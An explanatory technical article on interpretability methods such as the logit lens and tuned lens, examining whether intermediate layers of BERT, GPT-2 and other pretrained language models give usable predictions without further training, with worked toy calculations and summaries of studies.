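# Whether intermediate layers of pretrained language models yield usable predictions without further training

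## How a language model's layers lead to a prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities through a series of layers, often several dozen. Training adjusts all the layers together but scores only the prediction made after the last one. The earlier layers produce vectors of the same size as the last layer's, so a researcher can run an earlier layer's vector through the model's output step to get a prediction. Some people do this to see how a model arrives at an answer, while others hope to save computation by stopping once the model has the answer. Both uses depend on whether intermediate layers yield usable predictions without further training.

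### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which the layers then revise one after another. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer.

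Inside a layer, attention brings in information from the hidden states at earlier positions in the text (never later ones). A feed-forward network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position on its own. The layer adds the outcome to the hidden state and does not overwrite it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after l layers and F stands for everything the next layer computes. Each layer has its own F, and through attention F also depends on other positions, which the notation leaves out. The sequence of hidden states at one position is the residual stream. In a model with L layers, repeated use of the formula gives

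h(L) = h(l) + the sum of all updates from the layers after l

so the last hidden state is any earlier one plus whatever the remaining layers contribute.

To turn h(L) into a prediction, the model first normalises it, which means rescaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token v a score z(v), called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities: p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w. The model computes such a distribution at every position in the text. To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

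### Reading a layer early

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried on GPT-2 in 2020, is this same output step applied to an earlier hidden state:

logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

The logit lens sets the remaining updates in the sum above to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. Some accounts, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), omit the normalisation from the formula. This matters in practice because, without it, doubling the length of a vector doubles all its logits and makes the distribution much sharper.

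Northeastern University's *Week 1* course notes illustrate the method with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". At successively deeper layers, the prediction changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". Real readings are often less orderly.

The calculation can be done by hand for a model with a three-token vocabulary and two numbers per hidden state, if normalisation is ignored. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "the" and (−2, −2) for "cat". If the hidden state after a middle layer is (1.0, 1.2), the logit of "Paris" is 2 × 1.0 + 0 × 1.2 = 2.0, and the other logits are calculated in the same way. The remaining layers add (1.0, −0.4), making the last hidden state (2.0, 0.8).

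| Token | Middle logit | Middle probability | Final logit | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 2.0 | 0.401 | 4.0 | 0.917 |
| the | 2.4 | 0.598 | 1.6 | 0.083 |
| cat | −4.4 | 0.001 | −5.6 | below 0.001 |

The logit lens gives "the" at about 0.60, while the model's final answer is "Paris" at about 0.92. Whether this error can be corrected from the middle state depends on where the update (1.0, −0.4) comes from. If the later layers added the same vector to every hidden state, adding that vector to the middle state would recover the final answer exactly. If the update depends on words elsewhere in the text that attention has yet to bring in, no transformation of the middle state alone can recover it.

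Training does not optimize a model's middle-layer states to be decoded by the unembedding. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers.

Some recent models also depart from the additive formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with several parallel residual streams, which each layer mixes before adding its update: X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)), where the rows of X are the streams. Setting F to zero still leaves the mixing by B, so assuming no further updates no longer gives a single vector to read. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a design even further from the plain sum, in which each layer takes a learned weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026)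 trained a small multi-stream model and warn that most interpretability methods assume one residual stream and do not carry over directly. GPT-2, BLOOM, Pythia and the early Llama models all use the plain sum.

### What counts as further training

The logit lens needs no training. A fitted lens needs a little training to learn a small map from data. This map is applied to the hidden state before the unembedding. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is a fitted lens with one matrix and one constant vector per layer. For Mistral 7B, each matrix would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, compared with 7.24 billion weights in the model. Neither kind of lens changes the model's weights or behavior, so predictions read through either one still come from the pretrained network.

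Retraining changes what a model's layers hold. *LayerSkip* (2024) adds a loss term during training that also scores predictions from the lower layers, so that the model's output head (its unembedding step) learns to decode those layers. Applying the extra loss to all layers at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so the method applies it to only some layers at a time. Good predictions from the lower layers of such a model show what layers can learn to do, but they are little evidence of what an ordinary model's layers already contain.

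*Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) compares models trained normally with models trained while randomly skipping layers. Stopping even one layer early made the loss significantly worse in the normally trained models, while the loss of the models trained with skipping stayed steady over part of the depth.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measures the gap in Mistral 7B, whose layers he numbers from 0 to 31. With the model's own output head, the most probable token at layer 15 matched that of the full model 5.5% of the time. A separate head trained for that layer, with the model frozen, raised this to 30.2%. At layer 23 the figures were 19.6% and 40.4%, and at layer 27 they were 33.7% and 49.4%. Each trained head contains a whole unembedding matrix, so it is larger than the map in a fitted lens, and the heads were trained on only about 8,000 tokens. Fine-tuning three models on 866,000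 tokens brought agreement to between 35% and 53%, but this used roughly a hundred times as much data, so the improvement can't be attributed to retraining alone.

### Usable for what?

The most common measure is agreement with the final layer. Top-1 agreement, which Salfati used, is the share of positions at which both layers have the same most probable token. It counts all mismatches equally, however close they are. Rank captures how close they are by giving the place of the final layer's top token in the intermediate layer's ordering. In the toy example, top-1 agreement fails, but the middle layer comes close, with "Paris" at rank 2 and a probability of 0.40.

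KL divergence compares the whole distributions. With p for the final layer and q for the intermediate one, it is Σ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v)). For the toy example that is

0.917 · ln(0.917/0.401) + 0.083 · ln(0.083/0.598) ≈ 0.758 − 0.164 ≈ 0.59 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and "cat" contributes almost nothing. Identical distributions would give zero. The order of p and q matters: swapping them gives 0.85. Belrose and colleagues put the final layer first, as here, and figures from studies that do it the other way round are not comparable.

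Different measures of agreement between layers can give different results in real models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared each layer's logits with the final ones by cosine similarity and by how many of the ten most probable tokens they shared. In Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, the number of shared tokens rose in later layers, while cosine similarity stayed low or even negative through most of the model's depth. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed nearly the reverse. Its logits resembled the final ones throughout, but its ten most probable tokens kept changing.

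Agreement with the final layer is different from correctness, because the final layer can be wrong. Accuracy is the share of right answers. Perplexity measures how much probability a model assigned to the tokens that came next. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. If the toy text continues with "Paris", the middle layer's perplexity on that token is 1/0.401, or about 2.5, and the final layer's is 1.1. If it continues with "the", the middle layer's perplexity is 1.7 and the final layer's is 12. The KL divergence between the two layers' predictions is 0.59 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which token comes next.

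Belrose and colleagues found a case in which early layers disagreed with the final output and were more accurate. They gave models a sentence-comparison task with wrongly answered examples in the prompt. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and dropped to chance by the last layer.

Good average accuracy isn't enough for generating text, because each token the program picks becomes part of the input for the next. Wei and colleagues note that errors accumulate this way over long outputs. If a layer agreed with the full model on 95% of tokens, and the misses were independent, a 100-token answer would be identical to the full model's about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). That figure overstates the damage, because many misses are harmless. A layer that always chose "big" where the last layer chose "large" would have lower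 top-1 agreement but still write good prose. But one wrong digit early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong, and no per-token score separates that kind of error from a harmless one.

A program that stops early also needs a way to tell when stopping is safe. The obvious signal, the probability of the top token, was a poor guide in Salfati's experiment because his trained heads often gave high probabilities to wrong tokens. Even when the heads had to reach 95% confidence before the computation could stop, stopping early raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6 and saved 6.4% of the computation.

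### What a trained reader may have learned by itself

When a reader has its own parameters, a good score may mean that the hidden state already held the information in a readable form, or that the reader learned to do part of the task. Researchers first encountered this problem with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's hidden states to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its problems, including the finding that probes do fairly well even on networks with random weights.

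Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the transformers discussed here. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising.

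The control also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. The first layer beat the second on accuracy with real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the gap between accuracy on real and random tags was larger for the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. Ranking layers by a trained probe's accuracy can mislead in the same way.

This doubt applies to Salfati's output heads, which he trained on the tokens that actually came next. A head can learn from the current word alone that "the" often comes after "of", so part of the rise from 5.5% to 30.2% may come from what the heads learned in training. Belrose and colleagues reduce the problem by training the tuned lens to reproduce the final layer's distribution, including its mistakes, so the training doesn't reward the lens for predicting the next token better than the model does. The lens can still learn to imitate some of what the later layers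 do.

A low score is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions in training, treats a linear probe's failure as weak evidence that a property is absent, since the property may be present in a form that a linear map cannot extract. The same applies to the logit lens, which is linear after normalisation and is not adapted to the layer it reads.

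Information that a probe finds in a layer does not always reach the model's output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on how often a letter occurs in a word. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes recovered the counts from early and middle layers, even for words absent from the probes' training data, so memorisation of words is an unlikely explanation. The paper traced the failure to a few components in the last layers that suppress the correct count. However, a probe trained to predict letter counts has an advantage over the model's own unembedding in getting a prediction from a middle layer, because the probe chooses among a handful of numbers while the unembedding has to rank the whole vocabulary.

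## BERT: the output layer applied to every hidden layer

One of the first attempts to read a language model's earlier layers without further training used BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, published in January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) passed the hidden states from every layer through BERT's own output layer, which had been trained only on those from the last layer. At most layers, more than 80% of the resulting tokens matched the word already in the input at that position. That is far higher than Salfati's 5.5% for a middle layer of Mistral 7B, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because returning a word from the input is a different task from predicting a missing one.

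### How BERT learns to fill in words

GPT-2 and Mistral 7B predict the next token from the earlier ones. BERT predicts tokens in the middle of a text, using attention to positions both before and after them. In the training described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces the token with a placeholder called the mask token at 80% of these positions, substitutes a random token at 10%, and leaves the token unchanged at the remaining 10%. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the input becomes "my dog is ____", "my dog is apple" or "my dog is hairy", and the correct answer is "hairy" in all three cases. Training scores only the predictions at the picked positions.

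The unchanged tokens make up 1.5% of the text. Devlin and colleagues included them to bias the hidden states toward the word in the input. So BERT's training did teach the output layer to return words that are visible in the input, although only from the last hidden state. This part of the task is easy. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022), a study of masking recipes, found that the loss on unchanged tokens was very small.

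BERT's output layer passes the hidden state through a small neural network layer and a normalisation, then uses an unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. This matrix is the same one that turns input tokens into vectors, as *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) notes. BERT's two main sizes are BERT-base, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, and BERT-large, with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per hidden state.

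### Decoding words in plain sight

Kao and colleagues gave the models complete sentences with no masked tokens, because that is how people use BERT in applications. The sentences came from SST-2 (film reviews), SNLI (pairs of sentences for judging whether one follows from the other) and SQuAD 2.0 (questions about passages of text). They used the output layer to turn each hidden state into a token, then calculated the share of tokens that matched the input. They also tested several sizes of ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in all its layers.

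On SST-2, most models scored above 80% at their intermediate layers, and the other two datasets gave similar results. Accuracy was lower at layer 0 (the input vectors before any layer has processed them) and in BERT-large, which lagged far behind BERT-base, especially in the early layers. Training the models further on one of the three tasks (fine-tuning) affected the decoding only in the last few layers.

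The paper gives one sentence decoded at each layer of a 12-layer model: "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements." The decoded text suggests that BERT splits "bittersweet" into three pieces, which makes 13 tokens with the punctuation. Counting the errors on that basis gives:

| Layer | Tokens recovered | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | "it", the apostrophe, "and" and "of" become word fragments |
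| 1 | 10 | The apostrophe and "and" become fragments, and the full stop a comma |
| 2 | 11 | The apostrophe becomes a fragment, and the full stop a comma |
| 3 | 12 | The apostrophe becomes "was" |
| 4 | 11 | The apostrophe becomes "was", and "bitter" becomes "con" |
| 5 | 12 | The apostrophe becomes "was" |
| 6 and 7 | 11 | The apostrophe and the "s" after it both become "was" |
| 8 and 9 | 13 | None |
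| 10 | 12 | The middle piece of "bittersweet" becomes "soul" |
| 11 | 11 | The same, and "it" becomes "album" |
| 12 | 10 | "it" becomes a full stop, and "bittersweet" becomes "sadseet" |

At layer 0, the output layer recovers "lyrical", "mix" and "elements", but not "it", "and" or "of". Some of the later errors fit the context, such as "it was" for "it's" and "album" as the subject of a review that calls something lyrical. The last layer, which the output layer was designed for, recovers fewer tokens than layers 8 and 9, though one sentence is too little to generalise from.

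### Why visible words stay readable

Kao and colleagues left open why some models' hidden layers decode well. They considered two possible explanations. Skip connections make each layer add to the hidden state, so the original word may still be readable, and normalisation may keep the layers' outputs similar. They doubted that either was enough, because BERT-base and BERT-large have both features, yet only one of them decodes well. The two features therefore don't guarantee good decoding, though good decoding may still require them.

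The result at layer 0 also fits the simple explanation poorly. If decoding depended only on how well the input vector survives, it should work best at layer 0, where the word's own vector is fully intact. The output layer probably also depends on something that the later layers add.

*How to Dissect a Muppet* measured how much of the input vector remains in BERT-base's hidden states. It split each hidden state into a sum of four parts: the input vector, the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward networks, and constant offsets that the layers add regardless of the text. The input vector dominates at first, but its share drops to 0.045 by the last layer. This leaves the output layer very little of the input vector to use, so the other parts of the hidden state probably also carry the word's identity in late layers.

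In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) found evidence for this in masked-word models they trained themselves. They estimated how much information each hidden state carried about its own input token. The amount fell as the layers brought in context, then rose in the top two layers. Because a position can't regain lost information on its own, they concluded that the network recovers it from the other positions.

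This late recovery seems to depend on the 1.5% of tokens that BERT is trained to predict even though they are left unchanged in the input. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* repeated the measurement on models trained in different ways. The recovery appeared in models trained to predict unchanged tokens and was absent from those trained with only the mask token. The good decoding from BERT's upper layers may therefore partly result from predicting unchanged tokens during training. Decoding a model trained without them would test this directly, but Kao and colleagues used the standard releases.

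### Repeating layers

Kao and colleagues took their result as a sign that the hidden states at most layers have similar distributions. If so, running some layers twice should do little harm. They turned the 12-layer BERT-base into a 15-layer model by copying each of the first three layers and inserting the copy directly after the original. ALBERT's layers share the same weights, so the researchers only had to apply those weights more times.

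Without any further training, the output layer could still decode the input from the last hidden state of most of these deeper models. ALBERT-large, which normally has 24 layers, scored about 80% when run with 50. The exception was ALBERT-xxlarge, whose accuracy fell. The paper concludes that duplicating layers may leave a model's behavior unchanged, but the test is too weak to establish that. It checks only whether the output layer can recover visible words, so a model could pass even if it had lost all ability to predict masked ones.

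The deeper models also did slightly better after fine-tuning, gaining up to about 1 point of F1 (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.6 points of accuracy on SNLI, but hardly anything on SST-2. In BERT, fine-tuning could change each copied layer separately from its original, so the deeper models had more adjustable weights. The gain may come from these extra weights or from the repetition.

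Researchers have since tried repeating layers without fine-tuning. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports improvements from running a block of middle layers several times. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) is more cautious about plain repetition and hypothesizes that it pushes hidden states outside the range the model normally produces.

### Predicting a word that is missing

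A network whose layers did nothing could get a perfect score on Kao and colleagues' test, provided its output layer could identify tokens from their input vectors. But it would be useless at filling in a blank, because the mask token has the same input vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position. The information needed to tell one missing word from another has to come from the surrounding text through attention.

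*exBERT* (2019), a tool for exploring BERT's hidden states, illustrates this process. Its developers masked the word "escape" in a sentence and looked up which words in a reference text had the most similar hidden states. At layer 1, the matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the", which are the most common tokens in English. Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and from layer 6 most matches were verbs. At the last layer, BERT's guesses for the masked word included "pass", "see" and "breathe".

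*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each position's representation comes from other positions. In BERT-base the share was 15–20% overall, but 19–30% at masked positions in the middle and deep layers. Masked positions therefore take in more from the context than visible words do, whose representations come mostly from their own positions.

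*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) applied the unmodified output layer of the 24-layer BERT model to intermediate hidden states at masked positions. Each input was a Wikipedia sentence with one random token masked. The paper measured how often an intermediate layer's most probable token was among the final layer's top 1, 5 or 10. All three rates were close to zero in the first ten layers.

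These early predictions are bad. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ____", the top guess was "fellowship" at layer 4 and "cyclist" at layer 12. At the final layer it was "september", followed by other months. In a manual check of 50 sentences across all layers, only 52.8% of the top five guesses were even grammatically plausible.

The output layer did give usable predictions from layers near the end of the model. Stopping the computation as soon as the top token was far enough ahead of the second could skip about 3.5 of the 24 layers on average and still match the final layer's prediction 95% of the time.

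Yom Din and colleagues also tested whether an earlier hidden state could directly replace a later one. In BERT this failed between most pairs of layers, so they concluded that every layer changes the hidden state substantially, which is nearly the opposite of what Kao and colleagues had inferred from visible words.

Some of the difference may come from the model rather than the task. Yom Din and colleagues got their near-zero scores from BERT-large, the 24-layer model that Kao and colleagues found hard to decode even when the words were visible. Yom Din and colleagues saw the same general trend in the 12-layer version, but the two sizes' scores did not overlap when compared at the same relative depth, so size makes a difference.

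Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, provide a better comparison because they tested missing words in the 12-layer BERT-base. They considered the original output layer unsuitable for earlier layers, so they kept BERT frozen and trained a new output layer for each one. On statements such as "The capital of Germany is ____", the share of correct answers rose steeply only after layer 8, even with these trained output layers. Kao and colleagues recovered most visible words from much earlier layers of a model this size without any extra training. The task therefore matters a great deal even between models of the same size, although facts of this kind are probably harder to fill in than ordinary missing words.

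Later layers didn't always improve the answer. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ____", Wallat and colleagues found that "Philadelphia" was the top answer at layer 10 but ranked 26th at the last layer.

*How to Dissect a Muppet* tested BERT-base with its original output layer on text from the European Parliament, using the usual mixture of masked, random and unchanged tokens. Accuracy at the last layer was 57.3%. If the model got all the unchanged tokens right, it got about 53% of the masked and random ones right. So a middle layer that returns 80% of visible words isn't outperforming the full model at prediction.

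Yom Din and colleagues' scores may miss some progress in the early layers because they don't measure how high the final answer ranks there. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tracked this rank using idioms with the last word masked, such as "think outside the ____". They applied the embedding matrix to each layer of BERT-base and BERT-large, again without training. For idioms that the models completed correctly, the final word rose to near the top of the ranking in the lower layers, while its probability was still close to zero. The probability rose only in later layers, to more than 0.6 on average. Idioms are a favorable case because they have only one sensible ending and the models had memorized these.

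*How to Dissect a Muppet* shows how much a mismatch between the output layer and its input can reduce accuracy. BERT's output layer was 1.4% accurate when given only the feed-forward part of the last hidden state, 4.4% when given only the constant offsets, and 48.8% when given their sum. A newly trained linear classifier reached 53.8% from the feed-forward part alone, so that part already contained most of the information needed for prediction. The same may be true of BERT's early layers at masked positions, where Yom Din and colleagues got much better predictions by fitting a linear map from each layer to the last.

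## GPT-2: the logit lens

GPT-2 gives a cleaner test than BERT's visible words because the correct answer at each position is the next token, which attention can't reach. A few months after Kao and colleagues' paper, and apparently unaware of it, nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*.

The post used the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the last hidden state into logits. Applying this matrix to the input vector gives back the input token, and applying it to the last hidden state gives a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden states in between.

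### Top guesses, ranks and KL divergence

The main example was 20 consecutive tokens from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, with all the preceding text as context. OpenAI published that paper after GPT-2, so the model can't have memorised the passage.

One set of plots shows the most probable token at each layer. The early predictions were usually wrong, but many made some sense. After "We train GPT-3", one of them was "000", which would make the name GPT-3000. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive", though the actual next word was "autoregressive". After "aut", the first piece of that word, the prediction was "oreceptor" (an autoreceptor is part of a nerve cell) and changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

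After "model with 175", an earlier layer predicted "million" and the final layer predicted a comma. The correct word was "billion". Scoring by agreement with the final layer counts "million" as a failure, though it was arguably closer to the correct word than the comma.

From readings like these, nostalgebraist described a general progression. Some very early layers give nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers give shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style, then better guesses, which the last layers refine. Not every token goes through all these phases.

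A second set of plots shows how highly each earlier layer ranked the final layer's top guess. By the middle layers, that token was usually among the leading candidates, even if another ranked higher. The remaining plots show the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, with the final distribution as the first argument, as in Belrose and colleagues' work. The divergence dropped sharply at the first layer, then declined fairly smoothly.

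Later measurements on more text make the middle layers look weaker. Yom Din and colleagues tested the same 48-layer GPT-2 on 3,000 Wikipedia sentences, comparing direct reading with a linear map fitted on 9,000 other sentences. Up to layer 44, direct reading matched the final layer's top prediction less often than the map did, by more than 20 percentage points. The map matched it 28% to 45% of the time in early layers, so direct reading must have stayed below 25% there.

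Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, measured how often each layer of the smallest GPT-2 gave the correct next token, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text:

| Layers completed | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (input vector) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 (final) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

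Accuracy rises at almost every layer, which fits the idea of gradual refinement. But halfway through the model, the logit lens is right less than a quarter as often as the final layer. The tuned lens is nearly twice as accurate at that point, so the logit lens misses some of what the middle layers contain. Even so, the tuned lens has less than half the final layer's accuracy there.

These results mean that a middle layer of GPT-2 rarely ranks the final answer first. They don't contradict the rank plots, because both studies count an answer in second place as a miss.

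### What happens to the input token

nostalgebraist was more surprised by what the early layers lacked. Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, one might expect the early layers to look like the input and the late ones like the output, with a gradual switch in the middle. In fact, the early layers almost never gave the input token as their top guess. This is the reverse of what Kao and colleagues found in BERT, where most layers returned the visible word.

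The KL divergence plots seemed to show the same thing. The input was extremely far from the final distribution, while the first layer's output was much closer. The post concluded that GPT-2 immediately converts its input into a rough prediction and improves it over the remaining layers.

A reader called Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence is not a distance. It depends on the order of the two distributions, and the divergences to and from an intermediate distribution can add up to less than the direct divergence. For example, if three coins land heads 50%, 25% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.14 nats from the first to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third, but 0.51 from the first to the third. nostalgebraist accepted the point and added a correction saying that the picture of a jump followed by a smooth approach was misleading, because it treated the divergences as distances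 along a path.

The size of the drop is also a poor measure of how much information about the next word the first layer adds. The largest divergences in the plots were well above 30. A distribution that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would contain no information about the next word, but its divergence would be at most ln(50,257), or 10.8 nats. The input vector's divergence is so high because it puts nearly all its probability on one token, usually the wrong one. A layer could remove most of the divergence just by spreading the probability more evenly.

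At the suggestion of Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, nostalgebraist then compared each layer with the input instead of the output. This comparison still showed a rapid change at the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, too low to appear as a guess but much higher than a token picked at random. Its rank depended on the context, and three commas in the same passage had very different ranks. The early layers therefore keep some readable trace of the input, which the plots of top guesses had not shown.

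Readers also offered explanations for the change at the first layer. One pointed out that a guess made from the input vector can use only a single token, and that the first layer is the first to bring in context. A commenter in the online discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* suggested instead that GPT-2's first feed-forward network extends the input lookup table. The commenter had found, with "medium confidence", that the first attention step did little, while removing the first feed-forward network ruined performance.

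Belrose and colleagues found something similar in EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B model. They disabled each of its 32 layers in turn, and only disabling the first seriously harmed performance. If the first layer mainly re-encodes the current token, the token's identity may still be present in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. One reader of the original post proposed training a linear model to recover the input from each layer, which would help test this.

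### Plasma and repeated text

If the model quickly loses the input, it should have trouble copying a rare word from earlier in the text. nostalgebraist tried a prompt that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continued with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. Before that it ranked far from the top, which is an exception to the pattern in the rank plots.

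For the model to make this prediction, attention has to carry information about "plasma" from its first occurrence to the end of the prompt, so the information must survive at the earlier position until a layer copies it. At that position, nostalgebraist found that the word stayed unusually readable through the layers. The post's tentative explanation was that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them. But "G" and "PT", the pieces of "GPT", were poorly preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract, although they should be surprising too.

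nostalgebraist also considered whether the model might keep "plasma" as a prediction of the kind of word that follows it, but doubted this for two reasons. The layers don't share weights, so each would have to learn the conversion separately. The earliest layers should also then give sensible guesses based on the current word alone, but they gave nonsense just as often.

A second exception was text that repeated itself exactly. Even after several repetitions, the logit lens showed the repetition in the predictions only in the upper half of the network. A program that stopped in the lower half would miss a pattern obvious to a human reader.

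A test described in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* suggests why this might happen. A commenter gave GPT-Neo, another EleutherAI model, ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. At each repeated token, four of the attention heads in layer 6 attended to the token that had come next the first time, the right one to copy. The version under discussion is as large as the smallest GPT-2 and has 12 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 6 is the first in the upper half. If the larger GPT-2 also does its copying at about this depth, the lower layers don't yet contain the answer, and a better decoding method wouldn't find it there. The post's plots don't show whether this is the case, because they don't distinguish an absent prediction from one in a form the logit lens can't read.

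### Why the logit lens can work, and why it need not

To show that the logit lens could have failed, nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, but in which each layer first rotates the vector. The model would lose no information and give the same final answers, but applying the unembedding to its intermediate layers would produce nonsense.

The toy example from the first section shows how badly this can go wrong. The middle hidden state was (1.0, 1.2). Turning it by 180 degrees gives (−1.0, −1.2), which reverses the sign of every logit:

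| Token | Original logit | Original probability | Logit after turning | Probability after turning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 2.0 | 0.401 | −2.0 | 0.002 |
| the | 2.4 | 0.598 | −2.4 | 0.001 |
| cat | −4.4 | 0.001 | 4.4 | 0.997 |

The token that was least likely now has a probability of 99.7%. Multiplying the state by −1 restores the original reading exactly, so the error comes entirely from how the state is read. If the remaining layers add (3.0, 2.0), the last hidden state is (2.0, 0.8) as before and the model still answers "Paris", which shows that a confident reading can be completely wrong.

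nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't behave like this. One is the residual connection (another name for the skip connection). To keep a state as it is, a layer only has to add zero. To turn it by 180 degrees, a layer would have to add −2h, an update twice as long as the state itself. GPT-2's layers can't even do this exactly, because they normalise their input first and so lose track of how long h was.

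The other reason is weight decay, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. It favors many small changes over one large change. If the size of an update is proportional to the weights behind it, a change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, while spreading the change over 48 layers adds 48 × (1/48)², or about 0.02. Together, the two effects make layers more likely to keep the same coordinates and move the hidden state toward the answer in small steps.

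In *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking models, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that applying one rotation to all the hidden states leaves the output unchanged if the weights, including the unembedding, are adjusted to match. This wouldn't affect the logit lens, because the unembedding rotates too. Using a different rotation for each part of the network also preserves the output, but only with an extra matrix in each residual connection to convert between them. Ordinary transformers have no such matrices, so changing coordinates between layers would change their output.

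This makes shared coordinates likely but doesn't guarantee them. Ashkboos and colleagues had hoped to use a single rotation throughout the network, aligned with the directions in which the hidden states vary most, but had to abandon the plan because these directions differed between parts of the network. That alone wouldn't stop the logit lens from working, since the directions that represent particular words could stay the same while the directions of greatest variation changed.

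Some evidence also supports the small steps. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update with the direction in which the prediction loss falls fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly toward lower loss in 95% or more of cases. The match was weak, with a cosine similarity of no more than 0.05 (1 would mean the same direction), but the similarity between random vectors of that size would rarely exceed 0.0006.

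### The 2021 extension to other models

The original post covered only one model family and a handful of passages. Nostalgebraist also warned that hidden states probably contain information that doesn't show up as scores for tokens. In May 2021, nostalgebraist released a notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo.

According to *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, the logit lens notebook gave decent readings for GPT-2 at several sizes. For GPT-Neo, it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, though the larger versions did somewhat better. GPT-Neo also has residual connections, so residual connections alone aren't enough to make the lens work.

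The notebook also tried a modified lens that skips the layers in between but keeps the last one:

softmax(W · norm(h(l) + F(h(l))))

Here F is the update computed by the model's last layer. This still needs no training, but the prediction now depends on the last layer's computation as well as the earlier layer's output. The last layer is also applied to an input unlike those it received in training.

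nostalgebraist wrote that keeping the last layer helped dramatically with some models, while Belrose and colleagues call it only partly successful. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, no interpretable predictions appeared before layer 21, even with this change.

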